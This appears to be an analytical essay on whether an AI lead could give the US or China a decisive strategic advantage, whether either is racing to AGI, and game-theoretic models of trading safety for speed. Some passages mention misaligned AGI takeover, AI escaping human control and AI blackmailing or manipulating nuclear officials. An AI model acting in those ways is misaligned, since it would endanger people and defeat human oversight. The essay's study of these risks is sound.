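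Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI would likely give one country the power to coerce others. He argues that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines, and that mouse-sized drones could sneak into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. He also argues that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon replies that the attacker would have to destroy almost everything at once, with equipment that nobody could test under real conditions. Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because one breakthrough in sensors might expose many launchers together, or one software fault might save them all. The attacker could not reliably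 calculate the odds beforehand, and it could lose several of its own cities if it was wrong.

The defender would also respond. It could build decoys, which are cheap compared with the weapons they imitate. Fearon draws on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be too hard for any possible computer. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them to lakes deep inside their own territory, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

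Missile defence has similar difficulties. An enemy can use missiles that change course at random, and even a superintelligence cannot predict those changes if it lacks the necessary information. An enemy can also smuggle small nuclear bombs across the border, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

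Fearon acknowledges that how much these countermeasures would help depends on timing. Countries need years to build new submarines or redesign their command systems. The attacker would usually need years to build sensors, drones and interceptors as well, so the defender would often see the danger coming. The worst case for the defender is an advance in software alone, such as AI that could find submarines in data from sensors already in the sea, because an attacker could use it immediately and in secret. There is no public evidence that anyone is close to such an advance.

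One could reply that a superintelligence would find a method people cannot imagine. Rendall and colleagues mention the suggestion that humans trying to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks this kind of argument cannot guide policy, because if AI can do anything that physics permits, no defence is worth planning and nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a fair objection to racing for such powers, but it does not make them less likely to exist.

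Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not give any country a reliable way to disarm the United States, Russia or China. But the fear of being disarmed could still be dangerous. In a crisis, each side may worry that the other is about to strike first, which gives it a reason to strike before the other does. Fearon accepts this danger and considers it more likely than a planned attack outside a crisis. He proposes making second-strike forces more robust, but other countries might see the new weapons and deployments as threats.

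Rendall and colleagues give more weight to the danger, and AI would make it worse. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals may disagree about which is stronger. One may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already hacked its systems. A country that is falling behind may also hand launch decisions to a machine so that an attack on its leaders could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was an early step in that direction. A lead in AI could therefore start a war even if it were too small to give either country dominance.

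### Persuasion and control of information

The leader might not need weapons if it could persuade other countries to do what it wanted. MacAskill and Hadshar include such manoeuvring among the powers a superintelligent project might have. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cited by Rendall and colleagues, provides some evidence of AI's persuasive ability.

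Winning more arguments than a human expert is very different from controlling a country. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could get large majorities to believe whatever its owner wants. He expects propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has. Governments can also block foreign services, as China does with many American ones, and rival AIs may try to persuade the same people of different things.

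It is more plausible that AI could persuade a few powerful people than a whole population, and Fearon has a weaker answer to this threat. If AI could blackmail or brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, air-gapping their computers would not help. He admits he does not know what could be done in that case, and adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems in such a world.

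### Turning AI into power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how it would change the balance of power between the United States and China. He defines AGI a little more loosely than usual, as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He concludes that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country that had AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would have no way to turn AGI into dominance.

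Stokes sets out five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects within countries. The last two are easy to overlook in a contest for dominance because they can weaken the leader. A country that lost control of its AI would have to deal with that disaster before it could threaten others. One that replaced millions of workers with AI might be too divided at home to use its new strength abroad, which is presumably why Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

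The leader might also lose its monopoly. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and China could do the same. Theft would be most valuable while the leader had a much better model but had not yet turned it into weapons or wealth.

### What would have to be true

For AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, all of the following would have to hold.

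| Condition | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader gets very far ahead, or stays ahead for years | AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the leading companies are still close together |
| The leader can control its AI | Developers control today's models imperfectly, and nobody has had a superintelligence to control |
| AI can produce militarily useful discoveries that experts have missed | Good evidence in cryptography and hacking, little in public for other weapons |
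| The leader can deploy the results before rivals adapt | Early use of drones has helped in regional wars, but no case involves a nuclear power losing its deterrent |
| The new capabilities defeat nuclear retaliation almost completely | None in public, and Fearon gives good reasons to doubt it |
| Rivals cannot steal the AI or force the leader to share it | Theft of AI secrets has already happened, and no country makes everything needed for advanced chips |
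| The leader is willing to use its advantage | The United States did not try to conquer the world during its nuclear monopoly |

These conditions are connected, so it would be a mistake to estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. A very fast intelligence explosion would make the first, third and fourth more likely. It would also leave rivals less time to steal the AI, and the leader less time to make sure it could control what it had built.

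The leading country would need a much smaller lead in AI to coerce a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, because it would not have to defeat nuclear retaliation. This is especially true if it was already the stronger country. The United States and China can both coerce many weaker states today, and better AI would probably help them coerce more long before either could dictate terms to the other.

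## Are both countries racing to superintelligence?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI strictly, as having an AI policy whose main aim is to build AGI before anyone else. A country in such a race avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. A race also needs a finish line, which a decisive strategic advantage would provide. A country that competes hard only for a larger share of the AI market is not racing in this sense.

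The definition matters because the usual argument for racing depends on the premise that the other side is racing too, or soon will be. If China is not trying to build AGI first, the United States has much less reason to hurry.

### How Washington came to speak of a race

American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Altman wanted billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

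In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After ChatGPT, important officials came to accept the dominance doctrine and to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly.

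In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Politicians of both parties used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell on wanting to win, and President Biden insisting in a farewell address that America must lead.

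The Trump administration still described AI as a race, but largely redefined it as a contest for market share. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, then concentrates on removing regulation, building data centres and getting other countries to adopt American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. The focus on market share helps explain why the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take that decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

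President Trump's statements about AI in 2026 were mixed. In September he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls for a slowdown. In November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). He also said that superintelligence "may be too super", though the White House uses the word so loosely that he may have meant existing models.

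American companies fit the strict definition better than their government does. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they expect to build AGI or something like it soon, and each wants to be first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Much of that money will go toward serving ordinary customers rather than racing, but no Chinese company spends on anything like this scale.

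### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke accept that there is a race to AGI, but say American companies are racing each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

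*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies have used the story of an AI race with China in lobbying. Transformer's account draws on the same research. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. The chief executive of Scale AI, a company with a large Pentagon contract, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

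The idea of a race is a poor guide to policy because companies have used it to argue for opposite measures. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

China could still be racing to AGI, though. People who have an interest in a warning being believed are sometimes right, and Transformer accepts that some of the people telling this story are sincere. The lobbying record is good evidence about why Washington heard so much about a Chinese race to AGI, but only China's own behaviour can settle whether that race exists.

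### China's official aims

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Transformer reports that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Yet the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AI+ added "AGI-linked targets" to China's modernisation plans, and that Beijing and several provinces had included AGI in local programmes since 2020.

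Part of the disagreement is probably about words. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could simply mean software that is useful in many industries. An analyst who assumes the term always means AGI in the Silicon Valley sense will find many references to AGI in Chinese policy.

The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention the term, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but a government that had decided to race would presumably have chosen a path already. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were all very important but did not allow one country to dominate the others. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress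 that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious government project to build AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation argues more convincingly that Chinese leaders see frontier research and adoption as helping each other. If so, spending on adoption is no evidence that they have given up on AGI. For example, *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) reports that China supports "embodied" AI, such as AI in robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a route to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes state support for several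 other approaches, some inspired by the brain. This suggests that the Chinese government has a long-term interest in AGI but does not expect the next few training runs to decide the outcome.

The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* reaches a similar view. Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and finds that its approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

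### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. The leaders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. But Transformer reports that Z.ai had raised only around $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

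By November 2026 these companies were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

That distinction may not matter for long. A company that trains models to improve themselves is working on the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion, whatever its leaders think the result will be. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made their argument before these statements, and it now describes the Chinese government better than it describes Chinese companies.

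### Beijing's warnings about loss of control

On 3 November 2026, China's planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026). On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原) on the global governance of AI. Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing wrote, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

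Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A shorter article on *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later, so the wording was evidently deliberate. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had described.

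But the warning is only one sentence in a long essay. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations, and unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing did not call for anyone to slow down. The Chinese phrase 智能爆发 can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

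The essay makes it harder to claim that nobody in authority in Beijing takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but it is better evidence of what Chinese officials are willing to discuss than of what they intend to do. A government that believes an intelligence explosion is possible might want to cooperate, because a rival's mistake could be fatal to everyone, or it might equally decide that it must not come second. Qing leaned towards cooperation, arguing that no country can manage such risks alone.

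### Capabilities and hidden intentions

Many American strategists would say that we should focus on what China's models can do rather than on China's aims. Daniel Remler makes a version of this argument in *Red Lines*, which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises. Remler thinks advanced Chinese models threaten American security however far behind they are, and that policymakers should measure those dangers directly instead of asking who is ahead in a race. This seems right, if incomplete, because knowing that an attacker's government prefers adoption to AGI does not help a hospital whose computers are under attack.

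Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that both states are investing heavily because AI can greatly amplify a state's power. The historian Niall Ferguson also sees a real race between the two superpowers alongside the one between companies. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that only money and physical limits restrain either race.

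Intentions can also change quickly. China has engineers, electricity and several companies within months of the frontier, so it would have a base to build on if it decided to race. In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued mainly that China would come to take AGI seriously and then become a formidable competitor, rather than that it was already racing. Beijing could also hide a decision to race. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study, concluded that the United States and its allies could not gather detailed enough information on Chinese AGI work to make sound decisions about it.

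These are good reasons for the United States to watch China closely and prepare to change course, but weaker reasons to start racing now. A secret Chinese project would still need an enormous number of chips, which China lacks and which are hard to hide while running. And if China's intentions can change, American behaviour could be one of the causes.

### How a belief in a race can start one

International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma. When one state acts to make itself safer, it makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict.

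Suppose Washington restricts chip sales because it fears a Chinese race to AGI. Officials in Beijing cannot know whether the aim is to protect the United States or to keep China weak permanently, so they prepare for the worse possibility. They fund domestic chip factories and direct scarce chips to the strongest developers. American analysts looking for signs of a state-led project treat these steps as evidence of one, and Washington tightens the restrictions. Even if Washington was wrong about a Chinese race at first, its restrictions have now helped to start one.

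A rival's intentions are harder to judge with AI than with many weapons. A data centre that trains an AGI looks much like one that serves office workers, so neither government can show that its intentions are harmless by pointing to what it has built. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion may also feel unable to wait for better evidence.

Some of this is already happening. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses feed each other, and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. The complaint about export controls in *Qiushi* is consistent with this. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as Washington published its AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance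 made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is thin evidence, but it shows how talk of a race in one country might weaken people in the other's government who would prefer not to race.

Supporters of racing commonly reply that China would race whatever the United States did, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes. If that were certain, American restraint would achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. The Chinese record supports them. The government is interested in AGI but has not committed itself, so a rival's behaviour could influence it.

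### Telling a real race from a perceived one

Spending on AI does not show that a country is racing to superintelligence, because a country that only wants better factories also buys chips. The most useful evidence would be a government giving up something it values to reach AGI sooner. If Beijing moved chips from the companies serving its factories and hospitals to one frontier project, it would be sacrificing the goal it has stressed for years. Washington would be doing something similar if it took over the leading companies' data centres for a single programme. Neither government had visibly done so by December 2026.

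Secrecy would be another sign of a race, but Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their strongest models. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it expected those models to decide who ruled the world. A sudden end to publication would be an ambiguous warning, since Beijing might also stop it to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals.

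It would also help to know how worried Chinese leaders are about being behind. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why the American lead had not destabilised relations more. Krejsa suggested that even a narrow lead would be nearly intolerable to Xi Jinping if he believed what some AI companies say about their technology. Perhaps Beijing thinks it can do little except try to catch up. The simpler explanation is that China's leaders did not believe the dominance doctrine in 2025. If they came to believe it, the first signs would probably be emergency spending on chips, tighter control over leading researchers and explicit threats over American AI projects.

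## When do rivals give up safety to win, and when do they hold back?

If both governments came to believe the dominance doctrine, each would still have to decide how much risk of disaster to accept for a better chance of coming first. Checking an AI system for misalignment takes time, which a rival can use to catch up. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when caution is worthwhile. The answers depend heavily on the assumptions, and changing one can turn a race with no hope of restraint into one that both sides would rather avoid.

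### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

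A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. A large µ means that skill affects a team's chance of winning much more than skimping on safety does.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it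 ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble. The chance of disaster is

1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

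If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its lead Δ over the second team determines how careful it is. The second team could win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's. That would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) for letting the leader win. It will not bother to try if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.2 at full enmity and 0.4 at half. The chance of disaster is

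1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) if µ < e

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

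Rivals give up more safety when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Less obviously, information can have the same effect. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength have neither reason, so they are always safest.

The other patterns have some exceptions. When µ, the importance of capability, is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger because they are less likely to all be weak enough to gamble. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. When µ and enmity are both low, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

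In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. That is much less true now that American and Chinese developers can look up each other's scores on public tests, which puts them nearer the right-hand column.

### Two countries with one choice

A government is more likely to choose between broad options than to set an exact level of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The countries choose at the same time and agree about the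 benefits and dangers.

The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings on the cost. Accelerating therefore pays if

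(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If one country accelerates, both will bear *c* whatever the other does. The other is then always better off accelerating too, because this restores an even chance of winning and adds no further risk.

When the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had accelerated. When *c* is larger, each country will do what it expects the other to do, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

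They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Call the chance that a round ends without AGI *q*. In such a round the countries earn ordinary returns on the AI they already have, *C* each if both keep to the baseline and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, holding back is stable when

((1 − q) / q) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

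The left side of the formula is the temptation to race, which gets more weight the closer AGI is. It counts in full when *q* is 0.5 but only a ninth as much when *q* is 0.9, so ordinary returns matter more at the higher value. An agreement that was easy to keep while AGI seemed far away could therefore break down as AGI approached. The formula favors restraint only if steady development earns more than accelerating alone. That seems doubtful, because a country that accelerated would normally have better products to sell in the meantime.

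Even without higher returns, the threat of retaliation can lead rivals to hold back. Each country might promise to keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This works if AGI is distant enough and steady development by both countries earns more than acceleration by both. It also requires each country to be able to detect when the other breaks its promise.

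### An illustrative game

The following game has the same structure but uses simpler, invented numbers. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, which means developing AI carefully rather than giving it up. A safe win is worth 100 to a country, a rival's safe win is worth *L*, and a disaster is worth 0. The countries are equally capable, so each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, while a country that races alone always wins. The probability of disaster is *p* whether one country races or both do. For simplicity, there is no risk if both hold back.

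If both hold back, each can expect (100 + L)/2. A country that races alone can expect 100(1 − p). Against a rival that holds back, then, holding back pays only if

p > (100 − L) / 200

The threshold is 0.4 if *L* is 20 and 0.2 if *L* is 60. If the rival races, holding back is worth (1 − *p*)*L* and racing is worth (1 − *p*)(100 + *L*)/2. Racing is therefore the better choice unless disaster is certain or the country does not care who wins.

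These are a country's expected results when *L* is 20:

| The country's choice | p = 0.2, rival holds back | p = 0.2, rival races | p = 0.5, rival holds back | p = 0.5, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 16 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 80 | 48 | 50 | 30 |

At a risk of 0.2, each country does better by racing, whether the other races or holds back. Both therefore race and get 48 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. A promise to hold back is useless without enforcement, because each country would gain by breaking it.

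At a risk of 0.5, each country wants to hold back if its rival does, but still wants to race if its rival races. The problem is now mutual assurance. A country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At a risk of 0.8, a little more than a one-in-six chance would be enough.

The value of *L* matters as much as the risk. At a risk of 0.3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *L* is 20 but have only an assurance problem if *L* is 60. A believable promise that the winner would share the benefits and leave the loser alone could therefore move them from the first situation to the second by raising *L*, without making AI any safer. Hatred lowers *L*. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Eric Schmidt and two co-authors that officials in an AI race might reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War. For such officials,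 *L* would be below zero. If *L* were −100, the threshold would reach 1, and a country would hold back only if disaster were certain.

### The case against racing

If racing is dangerous enough, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also think it that dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They describe three dangers that a racing country would have to survive one after another.

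The first is war, because rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack or sabotage it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no reason to race against them. The project might stay secret, which is hardly possible for something so large. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

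The second is loss of control. Superintelligence would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. Fast improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI, and an AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of.

The third danger remains even if the project succeeds. The few people who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries, and could use it to end democracy. A race makes this more likely because it encourages haste and secrecy.

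If a racing country had a one-in-five chance of failing at each of the three stages, it would get through all of them only about half the time. That combined risk would be above both thresholds in the illustrative game. But a president or general secretary who expects to hold the concentrated power might not see it as a disaster, and leaders like that decide whether to race.

Katzke and Futerman assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will, which is why they think imperfect checks would be enough. But this conclusion depends on valuing a lone victory at only 2. A government that valued it at 12 would do better by racing whatever its rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

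A country that cares only about survival could still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. Building is then safer than holding back. If the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10%, holding back would be safer. The decision depends at least as much on how likely the United States thinks China is to build superintelligence as on how confident it is that it can control its own.

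Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risk is high because so many things could go wrong. They list takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse of obedient AGI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users ask. These rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. This is a good argument that the total risk is higher than the risk of misalignment alone. But a country deciding whether to race should count only the risk that racing adds, and some of these outcomes could happen even if AI development were slower.

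They also describe what may be the best argument on the other side. Alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend, may depend on more capable models, both for researchers to study and to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety work, and the extra time would be worth less than it seems.

Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. They warn that projects that neglect safety can move faster, so the least cautious developer may finish first.

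They recommend sharing alignment research even with rivals, because no country gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If both countries are going to race anyway, sharing is clearly right. In the illustrative game with *L* at 20, cutting the risk from 0.5 to 0.3 raises each country's result in a race from 30 to 42. But it also takes the risk below the threshold of 0.4, so two countries that had been holding back, with 60 each, would now be tempted to race. Partial progress on safety could therefore make restraint harder to maintain.

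### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the danger of losing control of AI as a reason for the United States to get further ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country with a two-month lead has no margin for safety, while one with a two-year lead could use part of it to make AI safer, for example by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion or moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules on safety.

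He thinks a treaty before that point would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. By contrast, the arms reductions of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could have gained much by cheating.

Formal models partly support him. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a leader may even hold back while its rival races. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that "pauses" develops AI more slowly and with complete safety. The important difference from RAND's model is that the danger depends on who wins, so a leader that pauses and still comes first avoids it.

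Suppose the leader would have an 80% chance of winning if both countries raced or both paused, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good. With moderate uncertainty about the technology (0.2 on Roussel and colleagues' scale), a leader that pauses while its rival races lowers its chance of winning to 65%, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 5%, and is better off as a result. The follower is still better off racing. If the two countries were level, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

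So a lead can let a developer slow down for safety without falling behind, but there is reason to doubt that a real leader would slow down much. The American lead is only four to nine months, and a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. A pause would also sacrifice the most when it was most needed, because each month of lead matters more during an intelligence explosion. A government that agreed with Aschenbrenner that a few months could be decisive would find it very hard to give them up. The leading company has even less room to delay, since its American competitors are so close behind.

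The record so far is not encouraging either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but reportedly never delivered it, and disbanded the team in 2024. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, and that the United States could then get the Chinese government to accept its terms, or overthrow it, without intolerable harm.

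Aschenbrenner is right that a close race leaves little room for safety. A lead lets the leader slow down, but a government that has raced for years to get ahead would probably need strong evidence of danger before it did.

### Nobody knows how large the risk is

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. In survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. In the illustrative game, 15% is below both thresholds, so the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. At 31%, they would be in one if *L* were 20 but not if it were 60.

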